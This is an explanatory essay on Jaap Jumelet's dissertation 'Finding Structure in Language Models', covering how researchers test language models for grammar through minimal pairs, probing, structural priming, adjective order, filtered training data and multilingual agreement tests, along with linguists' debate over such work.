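# Jaap Jumelet's dissertation "Finding Structure in Language Models"

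## What does the thesis ask, and why might linguists care?

*Finding Structure in Language Models* is the doctoral thesis of Jaap Jumelet, who defended it at the University of Amsterdam on 10 December 2024. Its central question is whether language models, the neural networks behind systems such as ChatGPT, have a notion of grammatical structure like the one people have. This raises the practical question of how to find such structure inside a network.

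For decades, programs that processed language relied on grammar rules that experts wrote by hand. Such a program turned a sentence into a parse tree, a diagram of which words form phrases and which phrases sit inside others, and worked out the meaning from the tree. Anyone could read the grammar, but writing it took experts a lot of work, and the programs struggled with constructions that their makers had not foreseen. A language model is given only text, with no grammar. As it learns to predict words, it starts to produce grammatical sentences. Whatever grammar it has is implicit in millions or billions of numbers, and Jumelet asks whether that implicit grammar matches the explicit one that linguists write down.

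A language model could write fluently without having learned grammatical structure. It might have memorised a lot of text, or might follow a shortcut such as "make the verb agree with the nearest noun". That shortcut works for "the keys are" but fails for "the keys to the cabinet are", where the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular.

### What a language model computes

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words from their context. Causal models predict each word from only the words before it, so a program can generate text by repeatedly picking one of the model's predicted words and adding it to the text. Masked models predict a hidden word from the rest of the sentence, which makes them suitable for tasks like judging a sentence's sentiment but not for generating text. Most of the thesis concerns causal models, partly because people also process sentences from beginning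 to end.

The experiments use two network designs. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes text one word at a time and updates a running memory, which must retain the fact that "keys" is plural until the verb arrives. A Transformer has direct access to all earlier words, which helps when related words are far apart. Jumelet grants that the LSTM's approach is arguably closer to how humans read, but Transformers predict text better, and most of the experiments use them.

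Either design outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole sentence under a causal model is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. That product quickly becomes minute (around 10⁻¹⁸ for the average sentence in one of Jumelet's test collections), so researchers add logarithms instead:

log P(sentence) = log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

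Perplexity turns the same sum into a score for how well a model predicts a text. Divide the sum by the number of words, flip the sign and take the exponential:

perplexity = exp(−log P(text) / n)

A model that gives every word of a text a probability of 1/50 has a perplexity of 50, the same as if it were guessing each word at random from fifty options. A lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better.

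Neither number measures grammaticality. *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2, a 2019 Transformer. The model assigns the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵, which is 64 times smaller, because its words are rarer. Word frequency, length and plausibility all affect a sentence's probability, as does grammar, so an experiment has to separate their effects.

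### Three ways to look for grammar

The usual solution is a minimal pair, which is two sentences that differ in one respect, one grammatical and one not. For example, researchers can test whether the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "the keys to the cabinet". Both verbs follow the same words, so the plausibility and length of the context don't affect the comparison. A program that only counts sequences of up to four words can't solve the task, because "keys" is too far from "are". Futrell and Mahowald report that on sentences of this type, GPT-2 gives the correct verb the higher probability every time when the subject is plural and 79% of the time when it is singular. Human accuracy is 85%.

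Researchers can use minimal pairs to compare very different networks because the tests don't require access to a model's internals. However, they show what a model does, but not how it does it. How convincing the results are also depends on which simpler explanations the experimenter has ruled out. For example, a simple word-counting model does fairly well on parts of BLiMP, a widely used collection of minimal pairs, because the collection doesn't control for how often word sequences occur.

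To probe a model for grammatical number, a researcher collects the internal states it computes for many singular and plural nouns and trains a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier then labels "keys" correctly, the model's state contains information about number. But the model may not use that information to predict "are". To find out, the researcher has to erase or change the information and see whether the verb changes. In *What can language models tell us about language?*, a lecture to linguists, Futrell (2026) describes an experiment in which Brinkmann and colleagues did this. They located the direction in a network's internal space that corresponds to "plural" on English subjects and added it to the network's state. This changed the predicted verb form, and the same direction also changed verb forms in other languages.

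Feature attribution explains a single prediction by giving each input word a score. Ideally, the scores for the prediction "are" would show that "keys" raised its probability and "cabinet" lowered it. Most attribution methods remove a word by replacing it with something neutral, then measure how much the prediction changes. Different methods often give different scores for the same prediction, and there are no known correct scores to check them against. Scoring words separately also misses effects that two words have only in combination.

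Futrell gives two reasons against simply asking a chatbot whether a sentence is grammatical and why. This tests whether the model can talk about grammar, as a linguist does, but the interesting question is whether it uses grammar, as every speaker does. Also, a model's explanation of its own behaviour may not accurately describe what happened inside it.

Jumelet sorts all these methods by the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis: what a system does (computational), how it does it and with what representations (algorithmic), and what physical parts carry it out (implementational). Minimal pairs belong to the computational level, and probes and attributions belong to the algorithmic level. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to isolate the small circuits in a network that produce a given behaviour, belongs to the implementational level and plays little part in the thesis.

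### Seven papers and the control of training data

The thesis gathers seven papers that Jumelet wrote with colleagues between 2021 and 2024. Its three parts differ in how much the experimenters know about the models' training text. That knowledge matters because a correct answer is only impressive if the model couldn't have copied it from that text.

In the first part of the dissertation, Jumelet and colleagues have no control over the training text. They take models that are already trained and study structural priming, the tendency of a sentence's structure to make the same structure more likely in the next sentence. In the second part, they either count how often adjective orders such as "big red car" occur in the training text, or remove a construction from it and train a new model on what remains. One study in this part concerns negative polarity items, words such as "any" and "ever"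 that are acceptable only in certain environments. In the last part, they generate the training text from artificial grammars, so they know the true structure of every sentence and can check the interpretability methods against it.

Artificial grammars give the experimenter more control but are less realistic. Even the richest one in the thesis lacks some of the cues in real English, so the experiments with the firmest conclusions use the languages least like natural ones. The thesis also relies on older models: small LSTMs, GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 are several generations old by late 2026.

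### What linguistics gives, and what it might get back

Chapter 1 of the thesis describes linguistics and language technology as two fields that influence each other. The influence of linguistics on technology is well established. Engineers no longer build grammatical theory into their systems, but testing a model still requires concepts such as agreement or priming. Jumelet adds that psycholinguistic tests may help predict how a model will behave in new situations and may reveal hidden stereotypes.

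Jumelet is cautious about what language models can offer linguistics in return, and makes only "modest suggestions", which the final chapter spells out. Researchers can use models to confirm linguistic theories. If a network that was never taught grammar learns an abstraction that linguists had already proposed, the abstraction may be the right one. Researchers can also use models to generate new hypotheses about people, and as test subjects in studies of language acquisition, because an experimenter can control everything a model learns from but can't do this with a child. Jumelet points to the filtering experiments, in which models acquired grammatical abilities from indirect evidence, meaning sentences that support a rule without containing the construction being tested. Such results bear on the poverty of the stimulus, the argument that children hear too little language to learn grammar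 without innate help.

The best evidence so far concerns new hypotheses and comes from a study by Lakretz and colleagues that the thesis singles out. Baroni (2021), who took part in the study, describes it in *On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing*. The team examined LSTMs cell by cell and found a small circuit that stores the number of a subject until its verb arrives. The circuit holds only one number at a time. In "The kid that the dogs near the toy like is tired", it stores the number of "kid" and has no room for that of "dogs". The network should therefore make more errors on the inner verb "like", where it must rely on nearby words, than on the outer verb "is". This prediction is surprising because the outer subject and verb are further apart, which should make them harder to match. The researchers tested it and found the asymmetry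 in the networks and, more weakly, in people. The work took about four years and covered one construction. Jumelet reports that Sinclair and colleagues have since followed the same route, from priming in models to eye-tracking and EEG data from humans.

The chapter also mentions neurolinguistics, where researchers use the internal states of language models to reconstruct brain scans, and it ends by discussing the dominance of English. Some languages are harder than others for current methods, partly because of how their words and sentences are built. To work out why, researchers need to understand the models' biases and compare languages. Jumelet hopes this work will also lead to methods that need less data.

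### The dispute among linguists

For some years theoretical linguists mostly ignored this research. In May 2021 Baroni found that six of the 514 citations of a well-known 2016 paper by Linzen and colleagues on agreement in neural networks came from theoretical linguistics. Three of the six were opinion pieces, one of them by Linzen. By 2026 the research was being debated. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published Futrell and Mahowald's article arguing that we can learn a good deal about language from language models, though they do not replace linguistic theory, along with 25 commentaries, many of them hostile.

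Sceptics criticise language models on several grounds. Bolhuis and colleagues, quoted in Futrell and Mahowald's reply, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), call the models "useless for linguistics" because they are probabilistic, need vast amounts of data, and analyse strings of words, whereas human language rests on a mental system that builds hierarchical structures. Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, add that models lack human-like priors and learn "impossible" languages, with rules that no human language has, as easily as real ones. If so, a model's success with English explains nothing about why human languages are the way they are. Dingemanse and Cuskley, also quoted in the reply, object that black boxes endanger reproducible research. Lidz and Howitt, in *LLMs are not children*, find that the models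 explain less than formal theory does about the character of human languages and how children acquire them.

The claim about impossible languages is the easiest to test. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on English and on distorted versions of it. They shuffled the words in some versions, reversed part of each sentence in others, and in others moved the marker for singular or plural to exactly four words after the verb. Unaltered English gave lower perplexity than every shuffled version, and random shuffling gave the highest. Moving the marker made only a tiny difference to perplexity, so the team also measured how well the models predicted the marker. They predicted it best when it came right after the verb, as in English, and less well, though they still learned the rule, when it came four words later.

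Bowers and Mitchell are unimpressed because the hardest language to learn was one with random word order, and several others were easy. Futrell and Mahowald answer that every distorted version was harder than English. In January 2026, Futrell told the linguists that two teams had since found impossible languages that seem easier to learn than real ones. He added that Hunter had objected that the original comparison doesn't properly separate hierarchical languages from non-hierarchical ones. Futrell concludes that models have a bias that partly matches human language but is weaker than ours, probably a preference for patterns in which related words stand close together. So Chomsky and colleagues' 2023 claim that models cannot tell possible languages from impossible ones is wrong for GPT-2. A weaker claim, that models can learn patterns that are rare or absent in human languages, looks right.

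Baroni warns enthusiasts against treating networks as blank slates. In an experiment by Kharitonov and Chaabouni, networks learned from four examples, such as "aabaa" paired with "b". The examples fit two rules, "output the middle letter" and "output the third letter". Given a longer string, Transformers and one type of LSTM strongly favoured the middle letter, while convolutional networks and a simpler LSTM favoured the third. Since the networks all saw the same data, their preferences came from their designs. A network's success therefore cannot show that grammar is learnable without innate biases, because the network has its own. Baroni would rather treat each design as a linguistic theory that makes predictions, and complains that researchers switched from LSTMs to Transformers because industry did. The thesis is open to that complaint, though three of its chapters study LSTMs.

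The sceptics are right that models get orders of magnitude more language than children, and Futrell and Mahowald concede this. But they deny that innate grammar is the obvious missing ingredient. Networks with built-in parse trees learn from somewhat less text, but still need far more than children do. Futrell and Mahowald also argue that calling networks black boxes is now an overstatement, since researchers can look inside a network and change its states at will, as with the "plural" direction. This reply works for models with public weights but not for closed commercial ones.

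In *Are language models models?*, Resnik uses Marr's levels to make a finer distinction. He argues that a language model is a good candidate for a tool, but that as an account of human cognition it is plainly wrong at the level of implementation, poorly motivated at the algorithmic level and problematic at the computational level. Futrell and Mahowald expect more similarity between models and people, arguing that a hard problem has few solutions, so brains and networks should converge. The thesis can avoid much of this disagreement, because a prediction that researchers go on to test on people, like the one about the kid and the dogs, requires the model only as a tool. But the suggestion that models can *confirm* a linguistic theory depends on convergence, so Resnik's doubt is a serious objection to it.

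Willem Zuidema, who supervised Jumelet's thesis, makes a friendlier criticism with De Heer Kloots and Boersma in *Linguists should learn to love speech-based deep learning models*. They argue that models of written text miss many of the interesting questions about language.

Jumelet's work since the thesis responds to the complaints about data and about English with *BabyBabelLM* (2025), a collection of training text in many languages on roughly the scale of a child's input. Earlier work of this kind had used almost only English. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) observes that this left open whether the lessons of that work concern language acquisition in general or just English.

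## Do language models carry structure from one sentence to the next?

Someone who has just heard "The boss gave the dog a bone" is more likely than usual to say "The guest threw the lady the pot". After "The boss gave a bone to the dog", they are more likely to say "The guest threw the pot to the lady". This effect is called structural priming, where the first sentence is the prime and the sentence it influences is the target. Chapters 2 and 3 of the thesis test whether language models show the same tendency.

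### Why priming counts as evidence

The two sentences about the dog describe the same event in nearly the same words. In the first, a double-object sentence, two noun phrases follow the verb directly. In the second, a prepositional-object sentence, the recipient comes last, after "to". The sentences about the guest share no nouns or verbs with these, so vocabulary can't explain why each prime favours a different version. Each prime shares its arrangement with the version it favours. Psycholinguists conclude that people represent a sentence's arrangement separately from its words.

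Kathryn Bock introduced the procedure in 1986. *Probing by Priming* (Jumelet, Sinclair and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with the prime "A rock star sold an undercover agent some cocaine". People who read this and then describe a picture tend to say "A man is reading a boy a book". If the prime is instead "A rock star sold some cocaine to an undercover agent", they tend to say "reading a book to a boy". The prime doesn't have to make sense. Jumelet cites experiments by Ivanova and colleagues in which sentences like "the waitress brunks the book to the monk" primed people about as well as normal ones.

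Unlike minimal pairs, priming also tests whether a model retains something about the previous sentence. Both versions of the target are grammatical, so the model can't succeed by avoiding errors.

### Measuring priming in a model

The models in the study couldn't describe pictures. Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2022), in *Structural Persistence in Language Models*, instead took a fixed target and compared its probability after two different primes:

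Priming Effect = log P(target | same-structure prime) − log P(target | other-structure prime)

For the target "The professor sent the tea to the band", the prime with the same structure is "A pilot bought a pie for an attorney", and the prime with the other structure is "A pilot bought an attorney a pie". Suppose (these numbers are invented) that the target has a log probability of −41.0 after the first prime and −42.2 after the second. The Priming Effect is the difference, 1.2. Since e^1.2 is about 3.3, the target is about 3.3 times more likely after the matching prime than after the other one. A negative score would mean that the target was more likely after the prime with the other structure.

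Because both terms contain the same target, its length and the rarity of its words largely cancel out. Prasad and colleagues had earlier compared the effect of one prime on two different targets, and their scores depended heavily on how probable each target already was. They also trained the model further on the prime sentences, whereas Sinclair and colleagues leave the model's weights unchanged and place the prime before the target.

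The team looked for positive scores for both structures, because a positive score for only one can arise without structural priming. If passive primes raise the probability of all targets, for example, passive targets will get a positive score and active targets a negative one, even though the model doesn't favor targets that match the prime.

For the test, they built Prime-LM, a collection of about 1.3 million prime-target pairs, by filling templates with common nouns and verbs. It covers the two ways of describing giving and the choice between active and passive. In the strictest part, the core set, prime and target share no nouns or verbs, use different articles, and contain no pairs of words that people associated with each other in an earlier survey. In sentences about giving, the prepositions also differ, with "to" in one sentence and "for" in the other. When prime and target are both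 passive, they necessarily share "by".

### What GPT-2 carried over

The team tested eleven causal Transformers from the GPT-2, DialoGPT and GPT-Neo families. Most showed some priming on the core set, but only GPT2-large and GPT2-XL showed it in both directions for both alternations. GPT2-large gave the target a higher probability after the matching prime in 60.5% of active, 81.0% of passive, 65.4% of prepositional-object and 72.1% of double-object cases. A model insensitive to structure would score about 50%, so the effect is real but far from reliable, especially for active sentences. Three masked models, including BERT, showed only a bias towards one kind of prime. The team suspects that they rely less on the prime because they have access to the rest of the target.

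Further tests on GPT2-large changed one factor at a time. Repeating words strengthened priming, and repeating the verb strengthened it more than repeating all the nouns. For active and double-object sentences, repeating only the function words (articles, prepositions and auxiliary verbs) strengthened priming the most.

Priming faded when the team put filler sentences such as "You might come" between prime and target, and it faded much more steeply for the giving sentences than for actives and passives. Priming also grew steadily as the number of matching primes rose from one to five. This result is harder to interpret because the team always compared the matching primes with only one prime of the other structure. Some of the growth may come from the model adapting to short, simple sentences of any structure.

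Nonsensical primes, such as "the iron threw the hero to the chocolate", reduced the priming effect in GPT2-large much more than they do in people. The effect turned negative for active and prepositional-object targets, and shrank but stayed positive for passive and double-object targets. The structural information that GPT2-large retains is therefore not fully separate from meaning.

The last experiment tested whether the model retains a hierarchy or just a sequence of word types. In the core set, matching sentences follow the same sequence, for example article, noun, verb, article, noun. The team broke this match by lengthening one noun phrase, as in "A lady with a red bag chased a minister". The added length shouldn't affect priming if the model represents the sentence as a verb with noun phrases around it, but should weaken it if the model stores only the sequence. Priming weakened in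 several conditions but stayed positive in all.

This rules out the simplest explanation, that priming depends on an exact match between two sequences, but it's weaker evidence for hierarchy. A passive sentence with a long noun phrase still contains a form of "be", a participle and "by", and a model could pick up that pattern without representing the sentence as a tree. Jumelet is also cautious, and refers only to "some degree" of hierarchical information.

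### Priming word by word

The 2022 scores were averages over whole sentences. *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair, 2024) looked at individual sentences and words, using only the giving sentences. It added larger models, including Llama-2, Falcon and Mistral at about seven billion parameters each, and versions trained for chat or to follow instructions.

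At first the larger models looked worse. The Priming Effects for the two structures were strongly negatively correlated, and only 26% to 38% of items had positive scores for both. GPT2-large was the most balanced between the two structures, and the chat version of Llama-2 was the least.

The word-by-word measure explains part of this. It applies the same subtraction to each word of the target, and the results add up to the sentence's score. Now compare two targets:

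- The girl gave the **ball** to the boy.
- The girl gave the **boy** the ball.

The two targets share their first four words, so those words don't reveal which structure the target has. Suppose a prepositional-object prime makes "The girl gave the" more likely by 0.5 log units than a double-object prime does. That adds 0.5 to the prepositional-object target's score and subtracts 0.5 from the double-object target's. Both changes reflect only how well each prime suits those four words, not whether the prime and target share a structure. Roughly half of the sentence-level score comes from this shared opening.

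When the researchers counted only from the fifth word on, the correlation for Llama-2's chat version weakened from −0.76 to −0.52. The correction also applies to the 2022 results for sentences about giving, but it doesn't overturn them. A bias of this kind adds to one score exactly what it takes from the other, so it can't by itself make both positive.

The measure also shows where in a sentence priming happens. In the core set, consistent priming in both directions begins only at "to" in the first sentence and at the second "the" after the verb in the other. People show priming one word earlier, when they choose between "ball" and "boy", but models do so only if the prime and target share a verb. Repeating nouns raises the probability of those nouns without affecting the other words, which looks more like word repetition than an effect of structure.

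### Rarer primes, stronger priming

To find out what makes priming strong or weak, the researchers fitted a regression to 30,000 items, with a separate baseline for each model. It estimates how much each of four factors contributes when the others stay fixed: shared words, similarity of meaning, how surprising each sentence was, and which structure each verb preferred. The regression explained about a quarter of the variation for prepositional-object targets (R² = 0.257) and slightly less for double-object ones (0.227).

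Shared words were the strongest predictor of priming. The models also showed the inverse frequency effect, in which rarer or more surprising primes have stronger priming effects. In English, "give" occurs more often with a double object, so "gave a bone to the dog" should prime people more strongly than "gave the dog a bone". In the models, primes had more influence when the model assigned them a low probability and when their verb appeared in a structure less typical of that verb.

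A program that merely repeated recent structures wouldn't respond more strongly to the unusual ones.

### Where models and people differ

Function words affect priming far more in models than in people. Sharing a preposition was among the best predictors of priming in the regression, while experiments on people find that priming doesn't depend on repeated function words. Repeating the verb does strengthen priming in people. *The lexical boost in structural priming* (2026) confirms this in an experiment that reversed the usual order of subject and verb, where repeating the verb still strengthened priming and repeating the subject still didn't. Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026), in *Patterns of Priming in Production*, cite a study from the same year by Sinclair and others that compared models and people directly and found that models predict human priming less well when prime and target share function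 words.

Some priming remains in the core giving sentences, which share no words at all, not even function words, so word repetition doesn't explain all priming in models. Priming also occurs across languages, and in *Structural Priming Demonstrates Abstract Grammatical Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2023), Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues take this as evidence of abstract grammar.

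People generally show stronger priming for prepositional objects, while models show stronger priming for double objects. Jumelet suspects that verb preferences explain the difference. The models prefer the prepositional object for most verbs, which makes double-object primes more surprising. Some studies of American English find the opposite preference, about two to one for double objects.

The test sentences may be partly responsible. Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?*, found that models prefer the prepositional object ("gave a book to the judge") when the recipient is a full noun, but the double object ("gave him a book") when it is a pronoun. In real text, the recipient in a double-object sentence is usually a pronoun, but Prime-LM uses only full nouns. The models' preference could therefore fairly reflect how English treats full-noun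 recipients.

All of these studies score sentences that the researchers wrote, whereas Bock's subjects produced their own. Jumelet calls for a test of what models write, and Pucci and colleagues have since run one with seven models, including versions of Gemma 2 and Qwen3. The models completed openings such as "The student sent the …" after various primes. All seven used each structure more often after a prime with the same structure than after no prime or an unrelated sentence.

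The inverse frequency effect was less clear, because double objects showed the larger relative increase but prepositional objects showed the larger absolute one. For example, if double objects rose from 2% to 4% of completions and prepositional objects from 10% to 15%, double objects would have doubled, but prepositional objects would have gained more percentage points. The measured rates are also somewhat rough, since the program that labelled the completions missed 35% to 42% of the double-object sentences in hand-checked samples.

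### Why doesn't nonsense prime more strongly?

Nonsensical primes such as "the iron threw the hero to the chocolate" weakened priming in GPT2-large, although they should strengthen it if surprising primes have stronger effects.

The two findings concern different kinds of surprise. A verb in its less usual structure is surprising because of that structure, which the next sentence can repeat, whereas a sentence about an iron throwing a hero is surprising because of its meaning. The regression also used only plausible primes, so its result may not extend to nonsense sentences.

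Zhou and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that models adapt better to text that resembles their training data, where nonsense is rare. A model that represents the structure of a nonsensical sentence poorly has little structure to carry forward, even if the sentence is very surprising.

The choice of model may also matter. The nonsense test used only GPT2-large, and Zhou and colleagues found no inverse frequency effect in any of the three GPT-2 sizes they tested. Running the nonsense test on larger models with the word-by-word measure would show how much of the conflict remains.

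### Is priming a form of learning?

Psychologists have two main explanations of priming in people. The first is that a structure stays active in memory for a while after use, which makes it easier to use again. The second, called implicit learning, is that people constantly predict what they will hear and adjust their expectations when they are wrong, with bigger errors leading to bigger adjustments. Only implicit learning predicts the inverse frequency effect, because leftover activation doesn't depend on how surprising the prime was. Both processes may operate together.

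A language model's weights don't change while it reads a prime, so any learning has to happen in its temporary internal states. The same is true of in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Jumelet describes priming as a simple case of in-context learning, with the prime as the example and its structure as the task.

Zhou and colleagues used the inverse frequency effect to test whether in-context learning is driven by errors. They first trained GPT2-small briefly on a single prime. This kind of training changes the model more after larger errors, and the effect appeared as expected. Then they kept the weights fixed and placed the prime before the target. GPT-2 showed no inverse frequency effect, Llama-2 showed a noisy one, and GPT-3 showed a clear one for sentences with pronouns but not for those with full nouns.

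They conclude that in-context learning is error-driven, at least in this case, and more so in larger models. The trend with size is less convincing than the effect itself. It depends mainly on the gap between GPT-2 and the other models, and the effect was no larger overall in GPT-3 than in the biggest Llama-2 model they tested, although GPT-3 has more than ten times as many parameters.

Jumelet offers a different explanation. If people learn from their errors, unusual structures in their writing will be followed by more repetition. A model trained on that text could learn this pattern like any other, without computing any error of its own. The behavioural tests can't distinguish between these accounts, so Jumelet proposes an experiment that could, in which a model is trained on generated text that lacks the pattern.

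Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, recorded the internal state of Llama-2-13B at the verb of a sentence that followed several primes. They averaged this state over many such sequences and added the result to the model's state as it read a target with no prime. From the fifteenth of the model's forty layers onwards, this caused ordinary priming. But the inverse frequency effect disappeared and even reversed, with verbs biased towards the prepositional object pushing the model further towards it.

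The recorded states contained something like an error signal, a measure of how far the prime's structure departed from the verb's usual preference. When the researchers altered this signal, the model's choices shifted by corresponding amounts. But simply adding a recorded state didn't make the model use the signal. So one part of priming in the model resembles leftover activation, while the error-driven part seems to need another process that this method doesn't capture. That process may take place later in the sentence than the verb, the only point where the researchers recorded states.

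Jumelet suggests using filtering experiments, like those in the thesis on other constructions, to answer the separate question of how a model comes to show priming.

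## Do models generalise grammar, or repeat what they have counted?

The priming experiments didn't examine the models' training text, so they couldn't show how much of the behaviour came from word sequences that appeared there. Chapters 4 to 6 of the thesis use that text, first by counting word sequences in it and then by removing constructions from it.

### Adjective order

English speakers say "large wooden box" rather than "wooden large box". The second version is grammatical but less natural, and it is the better choice in "Take a wooden large box, not a plastic one". Linguists have suggested that shorter adjectives come first, that more subjective ones come first, or that the adjective most closely associated with the noun goes next to it. Jumelet cites work by Dyer and colleagues in which the best combination of such factors explained only about 71% of human preferences.

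A language model might give "large wooden" a higher probability than "wooden large" simply because the first order was more common in its training text. *Black Big Boxes* (Jumelet, Bylinina and colleagues, 2024) tests how far such counts explain adjective order in the Pythia models. The developers of Pythia published copies of the models saved during training, along with the training text, a collection of about 300 billion words and word pieces called the Pile. In the thesis version of the study, the team took 2,678 sentences with two adjectives before a noun, swapped the adjectives, and checked which order the model gave the higher probability.

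The largest model, Pythia-12b, prefers the original adjective order in 94.1% of cases. Choosing whichever order is more common in the Pile gives 90.3%. The linguistic theories do much worse: 69.3% for subjectivity (on the 1,005 items with ratings), 62.4% for association with the noun, and 49.6% for length, which is chance level. At least one of the three is right for 93.1% of the rated items, but this means little, because three unrelated predictors with these accuracies would together reach about 94%.

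The model's lead over the counts is also partly due to context, because the model was given the preceding words and the counts exclude them. Given only the phrase, Pythia-12b scored 91.6%, 1.3 points ahead of the counts. A later revision of the paper used 9,396 sentences and found lower scores but the same gap, with 88.1% for the model and 86.8% for the counts. With context, newer models including Llama 3, OLMo 3 and Qwen3 scored 89% to 91%, close to Pythia's 91.7%.

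Even so, the success of the counts doesn't prove that the model relies on them. The counts reflect writers' preferences, so a model that had learned those preferences would match the counts too. Adjective pairs that are missing from the model's training data are more informative, but all except four of the 2,678 pairs occur in the Pile. The team therefore tested copies of two smaller Pythia models from early in training. They knew the order of the training text, so they could work out which pairs each copy had already been trained on. On pairs that a copy hadn't been trained on, with the adjectives in either order, accuracy reached about 85% at best.

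The thesis calls this generalisation "limited". In the revised paper, the abstract says that models generalise "robustly", but the discussion still says "limited". Accuracy is about the same in both versions and well above chance. It fell later in training, probably because the pairs still unseen by then were the hard ones. But the models may have learned only the position each adjective tends to take, such as "large" first and "wooden" last, which goes beyond memorising pairs but is still knowledge about individual words.

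The preceding words strengthened the preference for the original adjective order in 65.1% of cases, while words from unrelated sentences did so in 39.6%. Pythia-1.4b preferred "red small houses" after a sentence about someone's favourite colour of houses, and "small red houses" after one about their favourite size. In the revised paper, part of the context effect comes from the word just before the phrase, so the model may again be repeating what it has counted. Another part comes from earlier adjectives that are similar in meaning to the first adjective in the phrase. Most theories consider adjectives in isolation, so the context effect is a new one for linguists to look for in people.

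### Removing a construction from the training text

Chapter 5, which Patil, Jumelet and colleagues published as a paper in 2024, applies filtered corpus training to 15 constructions. The team started with about three million sentences from Wikipedia and used an automatic parser to find most of the sentences to delete. They trained five LSTMs and five Transformers of nearly equal size on each filtered text and on the unfiltered one, for a total of 160 models. They took the tests from BLiMP.

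Subject-verb agreement shows how the method works. In "A sketch of lights doesn't appear", the verb must agree with "sketch", not the nearer noun "lights". The filter deletes every sentence whose subject contains a prepositional phrase like "of lights", which is 18.5% of all sentences. The training data still contains simple subjects with their verbs, and phrases like "a sketch of lights" after a verb. To choose "doesn't" over "don't", the model has to combine two facts it can learn separately, that verbs agree with the main noun of the subject and that the main noun of "a sketch of lights" is "sketch".

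Filtering lowered accuracy on this test by 7.9 points for the Transformers and 23.2 for the LSTMs. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) rescored the unfiltered Transformers in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* and found 89.7% accuracy, so the filtered ones must still have been right about four times in five.

The result was reversed for negative polarity items (NPIs) after "only", such as "ever" in "Only Bill would ever complain". (Replacing "only" with "even" makes that sentence unacceptable.) When the team deleted all sentences in which an NPI follows "only", the Transformers lost 29.3 points and the LSTMs 6.9. Across the constructions that the filters targeted, the mean drop was 4.6 points for Transformers and 5.4 for LSTMs, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.58). Yet the Transformers were clearly better at predicting text, with a perplexity of 47.1 against 53.6. Jumelet concludes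 that better prediction doesn't bring better grammatical generalisation, and that both designs learn a lot of grammar from indirect evidence.

Both conclusions need some qualification. The two designs differ widely on individual constructions, but the averages hide this because the differences run in opposite directions. And a small drop after filtering is evidence of generalisation only if the model trained on unfiltered text had learned the construction. When Dai and colleagues trained the same kind of Transformer on the unfiltered text, it scored only 31% on NPIs in simple questions, which is worse than guessing, and 55% on sentences like "It's herself who Karen criticized". Models that score this low have little accuracy to lose from filtering. The case that models learn from indirect evidence is much stronger for agreement, where the models trained on unfiltered text did well.

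The chapter's discussion also claims that Transformers are "less capable than LSTMs of forming robust linguistic generalisations", although its conclusion says the two generalise equally well. The discussion's claim rests on a different measure. For each minimal pair, the team subtracted the log probability of the ungrammatical sentence from that of the grammatical one, then correlated the margins from before filtering with those from after it. The correlations were consistently higher for LSTMs.

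But a correlation doesn't show whether the answers are right. If filtering lowered every margin by the same amount until all were negative, the correlation would be perfect and the model would fail every pair. Filtering could also reorder the margins but keep them all positive, which would weaken the correlation without causing any errors. So the measure shows that filtering changes the Transformers' judgements more, but not that they generalise worse.

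### Agreement in 101 languages

Jumelet has since extended the agreement tests beyond English. Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) built *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, a set of 128,321 minimal pairs in 101 languages. They took sentences that linguists had annotated with grammatical relations and changed the verb so that it no longer matched its subject in number, person or gender. They also used the annotated text to check whether each language requires the match. In Turkish, for example, a plural subject before its verb takes a singular verb about 84% of the time, so they left out pairs that would treat this as an error.

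They tested 42 models. The best two, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 27 billion, both averaged 90.2%, and about 99% in English. Accuracy was higher for larger models and for languages that are common on the web. Further training for chat lowered it by about three points. The Goldfish models each have only about 125 million parameters and learn a single language. They were significantly better than all others in 14 languages, compared with two for Llama and three for Gemma. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) calls the benchmark "fairly simple" because these small models average 95.8% on European languages.

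Greater distance between subject and verb did not make models less certain of the right answer, which is hard to explain if they rely only on short word sequences. But they were less certain when the whole sentence was surprising, or when a noun with the wrong number or gender came between the subject and verb. A fully abstract rule would work equally well in surprising sentences. MultiBLiMP can't show what the models had memorised, because the team didn't control the training text. It lets linguists compare how well models learn the same kind of rule in different languages, though Indo-European languages are heavily over-represented.

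### Which sentences provide the indirect evidence?

If a model learns a construction it never saw, other sentences must have helped, but filtering doesn't reveal which ones. Dai and colleagues searched for them with influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if a training sentence counted for more or less. Training on a sentence moves the model's weights in some direction, and the method compares this with the direction that would strengthen the model's preference for grammatical test sentences.

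The team ranked 2.4 million training sentences in this way for each of the 15 constructions from Chapter 5. They set aside the sentences that contained the construction, deleted the 60,000 most influential of the others, and trained a new model from scratch. For every construction, this lowered accuracy more than deleting 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency did. The median difference was about 12 points.

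The influential sentences resembled the construction much more in structure than in vocabulary. One test pair was "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves" and the same sentence with "itself". One influential sentence was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has a pronoun that matches its subject but no relative clause. Grammatically related constructions also shared about twice as many influential sentences as unrelated ones. This is good evidence that the models learn from grammatically relevant sentences. However, the team didn't check by hand whether the filters had missed some direct examples.

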